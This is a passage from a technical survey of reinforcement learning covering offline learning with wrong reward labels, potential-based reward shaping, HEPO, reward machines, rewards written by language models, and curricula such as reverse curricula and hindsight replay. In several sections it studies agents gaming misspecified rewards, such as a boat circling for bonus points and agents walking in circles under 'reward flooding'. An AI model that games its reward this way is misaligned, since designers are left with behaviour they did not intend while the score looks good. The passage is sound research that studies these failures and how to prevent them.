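Suppose the labels lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Any return is then between −100 and 100. If the learner gives everything outside the data a value of −1,000, leaving the data is always worse than staying, whatever the labels are. The labels only affect the choice among policies that stay. In effect, the learner solves a constrained problem:

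maximise the labelled return, subject to Σ γᵗ P(step t is outside the data) = 0

None of the algorithms contains this constraint explicitly, but Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm still solves the problem approximately. Such an algorithm performs well for every reward function that matches the labels on the data, however low that function is elsewhere. One such function is the labelled reward minus a large penalty for each step outside the data, and maximising it enforces the constraint. The proof covers ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but not IQL, CQL or the decision transformer.

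Behaviour cloning has no long-term incentive to stay in states the data covers, so it may copy an action that is common in the data but leads to a state where all the recordings stop.

### The key and the lava

A small grid world shows how this can produce good behaviour. The agent has 20 steps to reach a key. It gets 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other move, and once it has the key it can stay there without penalty. The dataset contains 100 copies of the best route and 400 copies of a route into the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, while successful runs continue for all 20 steps.

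Behaviour cloning takes the most common action in each state, walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm for small environments, gets the best possible return, 0.92, whether it learns from the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

PEVI works backwards from the last step. If the data contain no action from a state at a given time, PEVI assigns that state a value lower than any return the labels could produce. The state where the agent touches lava gets this low value because the recording stops there. Successful runs last all 20 steps, so they never reach a state with this low value. When all rewards are zero, this difference alone gives the key route a higher value.

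With negated rewards, the agent gets a reward of 1 for touching the lava and −1 for reaching the key. It still goes to the key because PEVI assigns a low value to what happens after touching the lava, which the data doesn't record, and that low value outweighs the reward of 1. If PEVI had assigned a value of 0 instead, the agent would have walked into the lava.

Success is easy in this example because only one recorded route lasts all 20 steps, and an agent that stays in the data has to take it. The information about the goal comes from the decision to stop recording at the lava. An agent trained on zero rewards would avoid the lava even if the designers wanted the agent to touch it, and would then fail. A helpful bias in the data therefore rules out the mirror worlds in Everitt and colleagues' theorem.

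### Positive data bias and double robustness

To define such a bias, Li and colleagues take a class of possible reward labels, which need not include the true reward. For each reward in the class, they consider every policy that comes within δ of solving the constrained problem. The data are 1/ε-positively biased if each of these policies falls short of the best policy's true return by at most:

ε + O(δ)

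The O(δ) term shrinks at least in proportion to δ. A smaller ε means a stronger bias, which becomes infinite when ε is 0.

Recordings of an optimal policy have an infinite positive bias for any reward, because a policy that stays within them acts optimally. Data from poor policies can also have a positive bias if longer runs tend to be better, a pattern Li and colleagues call length bias. In the hopper's medium data, for example, each run ends when the robot falls, and the run's score is almost proportional to its length.

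Their main theorem assumes that the labels are bounded, that the data are 1/ε-positively biased, that some policy can stay within the data, and that the algorithm is pessimistic enough. With high probability, the learned policy then satisfies two bounds:

- its loss of true return is at most ε + O(ι)
- its discounted probability of ever having left the data is at most ι

Here ι becomes small as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. The proof also requires that breaking the constraint very slightly cannot produce a large gain in labelled return.

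Li and colleagues describe offline learning as doubly robust because it can find a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. The designers don't need to know which condition holds. But even with correct reward labels, the data must cover everything the best policy does.

The second bound suggests that deleting unsafe behaviour from the data is a simple way to train safer agents. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 simulated navigation tasks, using the ordinary task rewards. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised algorithm for each task did so on seven. On the four tasks that involved driving in circles, ATAC's safety costs were about three to six times the limit.

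### More data, more ways to survive

Recording more varied behaviour usually helps when the reward is right, because the data are more likely to contain a good policy. But more variety also gives the agent more ways to stay within the data, including bad ones, and the reward labels then determine which it picks.

The halfcheetah results show this trade-off. With only expert recordings, ATAC scored 94.0 with the true reward and 93.1 with the negated one. With a mixture of medium and expert recordings, it scored 91.5 with the true reward but only 41.0 with the negated one. The latter is nearly the same as the medium policy's 40.7, which suggests the agent learned to imitate the slower runs. Even a zero reward gave 46.4, well below behaviour cloning's 67.9.

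An agent can also survive without performing the task well. When PSPI trained on the hopper's replay data with negated rewards, the robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps in every run but scored only 31.0. The true reward includes one point per step for staying upright, and the resulting 1,000 points convert to about 31 on this scale. The agent had apparently learned to stand still, which the negated reward favours over running.

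### When the bias points the wrong way

The length bias depends on how a recording ends. For example, recordings of a boat race might stop when a boat crosses the finish line but continue while a boat circles in the lagoon. If the learner treats everything after the end of a recording as unknown, it will give finishing a very low value and favor circling.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem in Meta-World by ending each successful run with a flag that marks the goal as a place where the agent can stay forever. They note that the original environment has no such flag. Its successful and failed runs all last 500 steps, so its data generally have no positive bias. Adding the flag gave the learner information about which runs succeeded, even when the reward labels were wrong. Removing the hopper's falls likewise required someone to know that falling is bad.

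The true reward also influenced the experiments through tuning. For each dataset and type of label, the researchers tried up to four settings that affect pessimism and kept the one with the best true score. On the hopper's medium data, ATAC's chosen setting was 100 for zero rewards and 1 for negated rewards. A designer who has only the wrong labels couldn't choose settings this way, so the experiments show that these algorithms can learn good policies, but not that a designer could find the right settings without a true score.

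Choosing a setting from a few runs was unreliable, even when using the true score. With random rewards on the hopper's medium-expert data, PSPI averaged 101.1 in the two runs used for tuning but 58.8 in ten new runs.

Li and colleagues warn that the effect can also preserve social biases in the data, such as racial or gender bias, and that changing the reward labels can't easily remove them. Designers then have to change which behaviour they record or keep.

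### What later datasets show

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) give a clear counterexample in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They needed datasets on which a good score would be evidence of a good learned reward, so they recorded new ones and checked that training with wrong rewards failed. On eight Meta-World tasks with replay data, IQL succeeded in 56 to 100 percent of attempts with the true reward, at most 26 percent with zero rewards, and at most 2.4 percent with negated rewards.

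Both groups tested IQL on closing a box, which allows a rough comparison:

| Recordings for closing a box | True reward | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, scripted attempts with added noise | 58% | 54% | 23% |
| Choi and colleagues, replay data | 93.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Training on the replay data produced a much better policy than training on the other dataset when the reward was correct, but a wrong reward also reduced performance far more. This agrees with Li and colleagues' account of data coverage, although the two datasets also differ in other ways, possibly including the success flag. Choi and colleagues selected datasets on which wrong rewards fail, so their results don't show how common such datasets are.

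Shin and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a maze where the recorded agent travelled between random locations. Training with the true reward gave a score of 134.6, while training with all rewards set to zero gave 34.5. Such recordings don't show which location the designers want the agent to reach.

A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is accurate. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a policy trained on zero rewards as a reference for each task and notes that offline algorithms largely ignore rewards when the data contain only expert demonstrations.

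Li and colleagues also propose estimating how much the data help by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the worst of the three wrong-reward results. With 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give about 12 for the hopper's medium data and 1.7 for the halfcheetah's medium-expert data. The estimate depends on the algorithm and requires the true reward, so it is more useful for studying benchmarks than for checking a new application.

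When some recordings have correct reward labels, designers can combine them with unlabelled recordings. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that giving the unlabelled data a reward of zero often works well. The false zeros bias the reward, but the extra data can reduce other errors by more than the bias adds. Giving some recordings more weight than others can reduce the bias.

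Another option is to assume that only a limited share of the labels is wrong. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, 2024) studies recorded comparisons in which an adversary may have altered a fraction ε of the pairs. The method learns a set of plausible reward functions, then a policy that is pessimistic over that set. Its guarantees depend on how well the data cover the relevant behaviour but don't require the recordings to favour good behaviour.

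## Reward shaping and the methods that replace tuning it by hand

Offline learners can sometimes do well with the wrong reward because their training data contains good behaviour. An agent that learns by trial and error has no such data, so when its reward is sparse, designers usually add shaping terms by hand. Potential-based shaping keeps these terms from changing which policy is best, and several newer methods are meant to replace tuning them by hand.

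### How a progress bonus can reward going in circles

Suppose a boat starts in stretch A of a channel, and stretch B lies between A and the finish line. Moving from A to B, moving back, and crossing the line from B each take one step. Crossing the line earns 4 points and ends the race. With a discount factor of 0.9, racing straight to the finish is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

To encourage progress, the designer adds 1 point for each move from A to B. Racing is now worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. But a boat that shuttles between A and B earns the bonus on every second step, which is worth:

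1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

The best policy is now never to finish. Deducting a point for each move back cancels most of the bonus, but the deduction comes one step later and counts for only 0.9, so each round trip still earns 0.1.

### Shaping with a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and each move from s to s′ adds:

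F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If A has a potential of 0 and B has a potential of 1, moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The move back comes one step later, so it counts for −0.9. The net bonus for the round trip is zero, however often the boat repeats it.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

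In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. If it does end, the designer sets the final state's potential to zero. In both cases, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking of policies.

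Without the rule about the final state, a policy could gain by being in a high-potential state when time runs out. For example, if a race stops after one step with the boat in B, and B keeps its potential of 1, the boat keeps a bonus of 0.9 that no later step cancels.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping term without this form may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to such terms.

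The discount factor in F must also match the agent's. The hidden rewards in Skalse and Abate's halfway-point example are potential-based shaping with a potential of 100 and a discount factor of 0.95, so they cancel out only at that discount factor.

The theorem shows that shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the designer's original reward. If that reward is the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon is still the best policy after shaping.

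### Why the theorem doesn't promise faster learning

A potential that rises away from the finish line also leaves the best policy unchanged, but it sends the boat the wrong way at first. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. Shaping is therefore a first guess at how good each state is. It speeds up learning if the guess is good, but a bad guess slows learning until experience corrects it.

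The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would collect from each state. With this potential, the best action in any state has a long-run value of zero and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knew these returns would already have solved the task, so in practice people use simpler potentials, such as the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals reached.

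Even a sensible potential can mislead a learner at first. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the negative distance to the goal as the potential in navigation tasks. For a boat 100 metres from the finish line, with a discount factor of 0.99, moving a metre closer then earns 1.99, standing still earns 1.00, and moving a metre away earns 0.01. Standing still forever earns a discounted total of 100, the same shaping total as finishing the race, so the theorem holds. But until the learner has finished a race, the reward for standing still can make doing nothing seem worthwhile.

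Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022) prove in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that some shaped rewards reduce the number of samples an agent needs. They add these rewards to novelty-based exploration, in which an agent seeks out states it has rarely visited. Without shaping, the agent may search the whole environment, including parts irrelevant to the task. In their experiments, the agent with shaped rewards also kept its long-run performance. The saving depends on the choice of shaping reward, so the designer still has to know something useful about the task.

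The effect of shaping also depends on the learning algorithm. Policy gradient methods such as PPO usually estimate an advantage from several consecutive rewards. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, point out that the intermediate shaping terms then cancel, as they do in the proof, and do not affect learning. Algorithms that update one state's value estimate from the next state's can make more use of these terms.

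### Letting an outer loop set the weight

Most designers guide learning with extra terms that don't have the potential-based form, so they need another way to keep the policy from maximising those terms at the expense of the task. The usual approach is to try different weights w by hand and maximise T(π) + wH(π), where T(π) is the average return of policy π on the task reward and H(π) is its average return on the extra terms, called the heuristic reward.

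Bilevel methods instead use two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy on the task reward plus a weighted shaping term, and the outer loop adjusts the weight to raise the task reward alone. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an early relative of these methods, policy gradient for reward design, which adjusts the parameters of the agent's reward while the agent is running. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* uses the bilevel approach to adjust the weight of a given shaping term.

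A single inner step shows how the outer loop can tell whether the heuristic helps. If the policy has parameters θ and the step size is η, the step is:

θ′ = θ + η(∇T(θ) + w∇H(θ))

By the chain rule, a small increase in w then changes the task return at the rate:

η × ∇T(θ′) · ∇H(θ)

This is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. For a boat on the open course, hitting the next target also brings it closer to the finish, so the weight rises. In the lagoon, collecting more targets makes finishing less likely, so the weight falls.

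If the boat never finishes, however, the task gradient ∇T is zero and the calculation can't show whether the heuristic helps or harms. This is a problem because designers add heuristics mainly for tasks where early success is rare. The initial weight has to be good enough to get the boat to the finish line a few times.

### Using the task score as a constraint

Another approach is to keep the heuristic reward but require the policy to meet a standard on the task reward. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, do this with a method called HEPO. It trains two policies at once. One of them, π_H, learns only from the heuristic reward. The main policy, π, solves this problem:

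maximise T(π) + H(π), subject to T(π) ≥ T(π_H)

To handle the constraint, they introduce a multiplier α, which starts at zero and can't become negative. The main policy trains on a step reward of (1 + α)r + h, where r is the task reward and h the heuristic reward. After each round, α changes as follows:

α ← α − η[T(π) − T(π_H)]

If the main policy succeeds in 40 percent of episodes and the heuristic policy in 60 percent, α rises by 0.2η, which gives the task reward more weight. Once the main policy does better than the heuristic policy, α falls again. The heuristic reward has a fixed weight of one, so HEPO can outweigh a bad heuristic but can't remove it entirely.

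Each policy collects half of the data, and both learn from all of it, so HEPO needs no more experience than ordinary training. Because the estimates of which policy is ahead are noisy, Lee and colleagues take the median of the last eight before changing α.

With perfect training, the constraint would never matter. The policy with the highest T + H scores at least as high as π_H on that sum. It can't score higher than π_H on H, because π_H maximises H, so it must score at least as high on T. If circling in the lagoon earns 10 on the heuristic and 0 on the task, while racing earns 5 and 1, then circling scores higher on both H and T + H. Both policies therefore circle, the constraint holds at 0 ≥ 0, and α stays at zero.

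HEPO's advantage over simply adding the rewards must therefore come from its effects while training is imperfect. The multiplier can pull the main policy back when it falls behind, and each policy learns from situations the other found. Lee and colleagues' experiments support the second explanation. When the policies took turns collecting data instead of collecting it together, performance dropped in the middle of training and didn't catch up.

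EIPO, an earlier method, requires the main policy to earn at least as much task reward as a policy trained on that reward alone. If the task-only policy learns to race, this constraint rules out circling, and if the task-only policy is optimal, the main policy must be optimal too. HEPO has no such guarantee. However, when the task reward is so sparse that the task-only policy never finishes, any policy satisfies EIPO's constraint. For HEPO, Lee and colleagues chose the heuristic policy as the standard because it usually does much better than the task-only policy on complex robot tasks.

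The comparison covered 29 simulated robot tasks, 9 from the IsaacGym benchmark and 20 that involve two robot hands. Experts had carefully engineered the heuristic rewards. The task reward was mostly distance travelled or speed in locomotion tasks, and 1 for reaching the goal in manipulation tasks. With five runs per task, HEPO had a 62 percent chance of beating a policy trained on the heuristic alone, a modest but statistically significant advantage. EIPO beat task-only training but not heuristic-only training. Adding the two rewards with equal weight did slightly worse than the heuristic alone.

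### Twelve rewards written by non-experts

An expert's reward leaves little room for improvement, so Lee and colleagues also gave twelve graduate students a short time to write heuristic rewards for making a robot arm open a cabinet. The students, whose experience of machine learning and robotics varied, wrote a reward, trained a policy, watched videos of it, and revised the reward. Half of them used HEPO and half used PPO, so that the rewards wouldn't all suit the same algorithm.

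Lee and colleagues then trained policies with each of the twelve final rewards. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and PPO with the expert reward scores 1, HEPO scored 0.94 and PPO with the students' rewards alone scored 0.44. These are averages over the middle half of the runs, which limits the influence of outliers. HEPO did significantly better with nine of the twelve rewards.

Some of the students' mistakes were small. One reward gave the penalty on large movements a weight of 1, compared with 7.5 in the expert version. Two others had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. HEPO did better with better heuristics, and its average score had a correlation of 0.9 with PPO's average score on the same reward.

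The difference between 0.94 and 0.44 probably overstates what the constraint contributes, because HEPO received the task reward as well as the heuristic, while plain PPO received only the heuristic. The study reports no result for adding the two rewards together on these twelve functions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from just having the task reward. The study also covers only one task.

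In other tests, HEPO did need less tuning. On three robot tasks, it performed well across a wide range of weights on the heuristic, while simple addition was sensitive to the weight. HEPO also worked with an exploration bonus as the heuristic. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, it matched a published PPO result with a fifth of the training data.

Potential-based shaping scored 0.00 with the students' rewards, and on the 29 benchmark tasks it did no better than the task reward alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that its guarantee rarely holds in practice. But the guarantee is about the best possible policy, which a limited training run may never reach, so these results can't disprove it.

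The comparison also put shaping at a disadvantage, because Lee and colleagues used the heuristic reward as the potential. A heuristic reward measures how well things are going at one moment, while a useful potential estimates the reward still to come. For example, a per-step reward for moving towards the cabinet is high while the arm is moving and drops to zero when it arrives, so using it as a potential would penalise arrival. A designer therefore can't expect a hand-written reward to work well as a potential. Lee and colleagues also trained with PPO, for which Juliani and colleagues expect shaping terms to cancel.

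HEPO can compensate for a heuristic with the wrong weights, but it still needs a correct task score. If the score is wrong, raising α pushes the policy harder towards the wrong behaviour. In CoastRunners, HEPO would have had no other signal to correct the game's points. Training two policies also takes more memory, which Lee and colleagues expect to be an obstacle for large language models.

### Learning a potential from someone else's recordings

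A designer can estimate a potential from recordings of another agent instead of writing it by hand. Juliani and colleagues study recordings of an agent that has sensors the learner lacks. The readings from those sensors are hidden confounders, meaning they affect both the recorded action and its result.

Suppose a captain can see the wind and opens the throttle fully only when it is safe, which is 60 percent of the time. Those runs earn 0.9 on average. A boat controller that learns from recordings of them but has no wind sensor might estimate that full throttle earns 0.9 in any weather. If full throttle earns nothing in the remaining 40 percent, its average is only 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. More recordings of the captain wouldn't show whether this is so, because the captain never uses full throttle in bad wind.

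They can provide an upper limit, though. If no reward exceeds 1, full throttle is worth at most 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. Juliani and colleagues extend this calculation to long tasks with an equation for an upper bound V̄ on the best value of each state:

V̄(s) = max over x of { P(x | s) × [r(s, x) + γ E V̄(s′)] + P(not x | s) × [b + γ max V̄] }

Here P(x | s) is how often the recorded agent took action x in state s, r(s, x) is the average reward it then got, E V̄(s′) is the average bound for the state it reached, and b is the highest possible reward. For the times the recorded agent did something else, the equation uses the best result that x could have had. The learner can be optimistic because it will train in the real environment afterwards, which a pessimistic offline learner will not.

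The upper bound V̄ then serves as the potential. For robots with continuous movements, neural networks approximate several parts of the equation, and the proof that V̄ is an upper bound doesn't cover these approximations. A bad estimate can slow learning, but any bounded potential leaves the best policy unchanged.

They tested the method in 18 settings by hiding some of the observations in six simulated robot tasks. The scores below are the best average returns that each method reached during training:

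| Task and hidden observation | No shaping | Potential from ordinary value estimates | Potential from the upper bound | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 2,762 | 2,432 |
| Hopper, all four joint and torso angles | 304 | 557 | 305 | 460 |
| Halfcheetah, angle of the front tip | 2,013 | 2,039 | 2,055 | 7,957 |
| Walker, forward speed | 3,640 | 3,766 | 4,295 | 1,105 |
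| Ant, one rotation speed | 3,750 | 3,190 | 2,963 | 1,225 |

Across all 18 settings, shaping with the upper bound raised the median score by 9 percent compared with no shaping, while potentials from ordinary value estimates lowered it by 15 percent. The method helped most when the hidden observation strongly affected the reward but the robot could still do the task without it. With all four angles hidden, the hopper learned almost nothing.

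Shaping can't replace missing information. For the halfcheetah, an agent that remembered earlier observations did nearly four times as well, presumably because it could work out the missing angle from its recent movements. The results also vary widely between runs. When the hopper's thigh angle is missing, its scores have standard deviations of 1,123 with no shaping and 836 with the upper bound.

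### Reward machines from unreliable sensors

In some tasks, the reward depends on what the agent has already done. In a standard test, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office, so reaching the office counts only if it already has the coffee. A reward machine tracks this with a small set of stages, such as "no coffee", "has coffee", "done" and "failed", and rules for moving between them. The stages also provide a natural potential for reward shaping, which rises as fewer transitions remain before the task is done.

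Researchers already had methods for learning these machines from experience, but most assumed perfect sensors. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, drop this assumption. In their example, 2 of 108 grid cells contain a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor is right 99 percent of the time in every cell. When it fires, the probability that the robot has really found coffee is only 65 percent:

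(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) = 0.65

The agent therefore keeps a probability for each stage and uses the average potential, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if "no coffee" and "has coffee" both have a potential of 3 and "done" has a potential of 4, the average rises from 3 to 3.5 when the agent goes from being certain of "no coffee" to an even split between "has coffee" and "done". With a discount factor of 0.9, this change adds 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15 to the reward.

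The machine allows for coffee and office being in the same place, so the first two stages are both one transition from the end and have the same potential. A robot that only fetches the coffee therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, the same as for standing still. Counting transitions can miss real progress even when the machine describes the task correctly.

To learn the machine, the method treats each episode's sensor readings as uncertain evidence and draws ten versions of what may have happened. A logic-based learning program then looks for a simple machine that accepts the successful episodes and rejects the failed ones. The program can leave some examples unexplained for a penalty, so it doesn't have to add rules to fit every sensor error. When the machine's predictions of how episodes end become too inaccurate, the method learns a new machine and restarts the policy.

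In the office tasks, one or two of the sensors were 100, 90 or 80 percent accurate. The learned machines worked about as well as correct machines written by hand, although the agents took longer to train. The main exception was the hardest task, in which the robot had to visit four places in order, when sensor accuracy was 80 percent. A method that ignored sensor errors did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

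Longer tasks remain difficult. When the sensor at every required location was 80 percent accurate, agents did well with sequences of up to three locations, began to struggle at four, and mostly failed at five. The chance of five correct detections in a row is about one in three, so successful episodes without errors are rare.

In the coffee task, potential-based shaping sped up training and slightly raised the final return. The benefit was about the same at every noise level. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier version of the method and found that shaping helped more as noise increased. Parać and colleagues suggest that the newer version depends less on shaping because it collects more episodes before learning its first machine.

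All these results assume that the agent knows for certain whether each episode succeeded, failed or was still unfinished, so the method handles errors about the steps of a task but not errors in the final reward. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could judge the status of each episode.

### When language models write the reward

Language models can now write shaping code. Eureka has a model propose many reward functions and keeps improving those that train the best policies. Text2Reward generates reward code from a written description of the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines why such rewards fail, using rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for sparse-reward tasks in small grid worlds, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal.

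Two kinds of failure were common. The first is reward flooding, where small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal only about 5 percent of the time. The boat that shuttles between A and B fails in the same way. The second is misunderstanding the environment's code, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to have any effect.

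These functions need not have the potential-based form, so they aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Wang and colleagues note that even a bonus the agent can collect only once may change which route it prefers, though it can't reward the agent for circling endlessly.

They then let the model revise its rewards. After a short trial run, a program measured the success rate and the average shaped reward, and warned the model if the pattern matched a known failure. The model could revise its function up to three times before the full training run. These are average success rates over ten runs:

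| Task | No shaping | Model's first attempt | After revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8 × 8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock a door, pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Six rooms in a row | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

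Shaping can do harm. In the lava and four-room tasks, every kind of added reward, including those written by people, did worse on average than no added reward. In the tasks with keys, shaping produced large gains that didn't come from the extra trial runs alone. Training without shaping for the same total number of episodes reached only 4.7 percent on the key and door task and 12.9 percent on the corridor task.

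However, the revised rewards came with more than feedback. The prompts for revisions also listed common mistakes to avoid, which the prompt for the first attempt did not. When Wang and colleagues gave the model this advice and a full description of the code from the start, much of the difference disappeared:

| Model and task | First attempt with full advice | After revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, key and door | 79.2% | 94.6% |
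| Haiku 4.5, corridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5, key and door | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5, corridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, key and door | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, corridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Generating three initial reward functions and keeping the best after short trial runs also worked well, reaching 92.3 percent on the key and door task. Differences between the reward functions the model wrote accounted for an estimated 96 percent of the variation in success on that task, so discarding a bad function can help as much as repairing it.

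The automatic warnings were sometimes wrong. The program warned of reward hacking when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20 percent. But an agent can also collect a lot of shaped reward early in training because it is making progress and hasn't finished the task yet. In a small test on the corridor task, with three runs per version, turning this warning off raised success from 71 to 100 percent.

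The simulated running tasks have no success criterion, so the software always recorded a success rate of zero while the reward was in the thousands. It wrongly reported reward hacking every time, and the model then removed parts of the reward that had been working. On the one-legged hopper, the revised rewards led to a return of 525, compared with 882 for training on the ordinary reward for the same total number of episodes. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning with one triggered by returns that fell or stayed flat. This ended the false alarms, but the revised rewards still brought no reliable improvement.

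## Curricula that make a sparse reward learnable

A curriculum changes which tasks, starting states or goals the agent practises on so that the agent earns the real reward more often. Unlike reward shaping, it does not change the reward itself.

Suppose the goal is ten steps to the right of the entrance to a corridor. The agent gets 1 if it reaches the goal within ten moves and 0 otherwise, and at first it moves left or right at random. From the entrance, it succeeds only if all ten moves go right, which happens once in 1,024 attempts. Starting closer improves its chances quickly:

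| Steps from the goal | Success with random moves |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 10.9% |
| 3 | 34.4% |
| 1 | 75.4% |

Learning to reach the goal from nearby also helps the agent when it starts further away. Once it can walk straight to the goal from up to five steps away, it only has to reach that part of the corridor by chance. Its success rate from seven steps away then rises from 2 percent to 38 percent.

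### Starting next to the goal

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, traces this idea to early work by Asada and colleagues, who started the agent close to its goal and moved the start back in stages. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, automated the choice of starting states:

1. The designer supplies one state in which the task is done, such as a key in its final position in a lock.
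2. From there, the robot makes short runs of 50 random actions. The method collects 10,000 states this way and picks 200 of them as new starting states.
3. It adds 100 useful starting states from earlier rounds, so that the policy doesn't forget them, and trains the policy from all 300.
4. It keeps the starting states from which the policy succeeds between 10 and 90 percent of the time, and repeats the process from those.

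Random actions lead only to states that the robot can physically reach, whereas a small random change to the joint angles could put the arm inside another object.

The method needs a simulator that can start the robot in any state. Random actions must also be able to lead from the goal to the real starting states and back. Cooking an egg fails this condition, because no sequence of actions turns an omelette back into a whole egg.

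Florensa and colleagues point out that changing the starting states doesn't change the best policy, as long as the same states remain possible. Potential-based shaping gives a similar guarantee.

The reverse curriculum was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to put a ring on a peg or turn a key in a lock. With ordinary training, which used starting states from the whole area around the goal, the arm succeeded about 10 percent of the time with the ring and 2 percent with the key, and only from states very close to the goal. With the reverse curriculum, it learned to succeed from many distant states.

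The ring task also shows why shaping can fail. If the reward depends on the distance between the ring and the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to place the ring beside the peg and never learns to lift it over the top. Adding a distance penalty to the reverse curriculum made little difference on the ring task and considerably worsened performance on the key task. The policy didn't need the penalty near the goal, and distance was a poor guide to what the arm should do next when it was further away.

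Later work found weaknesses in how the set of starting states expands. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, note that the set can become lopsided, which slows its expansion or makes the policy overfit, so they train several policies in parallel and periodically exchange their value estimates. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) points out that random actions are unlikely to reach difficult states, so it picks starting states by working backwards through a recorded demonstration, which someone has to provide.

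### Learning from the goal the agent did reach

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gets a similar effect without controlling where the agent starts. Suppose the agent tries to reach the end of the corridor and stops after four steps. It has failed, but the same moves would have succeeded if the goal had been four steps away. The method stores the attempt with both the original goal and the closer one, and recalculates the reward for the closer one.

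The policy takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about nearby goals can carry over to distant ones. Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the environment responds to them. Relabelling requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen by a different policy.

In a simple test, the agent had to turn one row of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time. With 40 digits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent rewarded only for matching the target will almost never be rewarded. A standard algorithm solved the task for up to 13 digits, and with relabelling it solved the task for up to 50.

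The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. Without relabelling, the algorithm solved none of these tasks. A bonus for visiting new states helped only a little, and only with sliding. With relabelling, the arm learned all three almost perfectly. The best version took its extra goals from states the arm reached later in the same attempt, usually four or eight per step. Using more than eight extra goals per step worsened the results, because too little of the data still had the original goal.

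Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the success reward with several shaped rewards based on the distance between the object and its target. None of these worked on any task, with or without relabelling. They suggest that the shaped rewards differed too much from the actual test of success, and that penalising moves in the wrong direction taught some agents not to touch the box at all.

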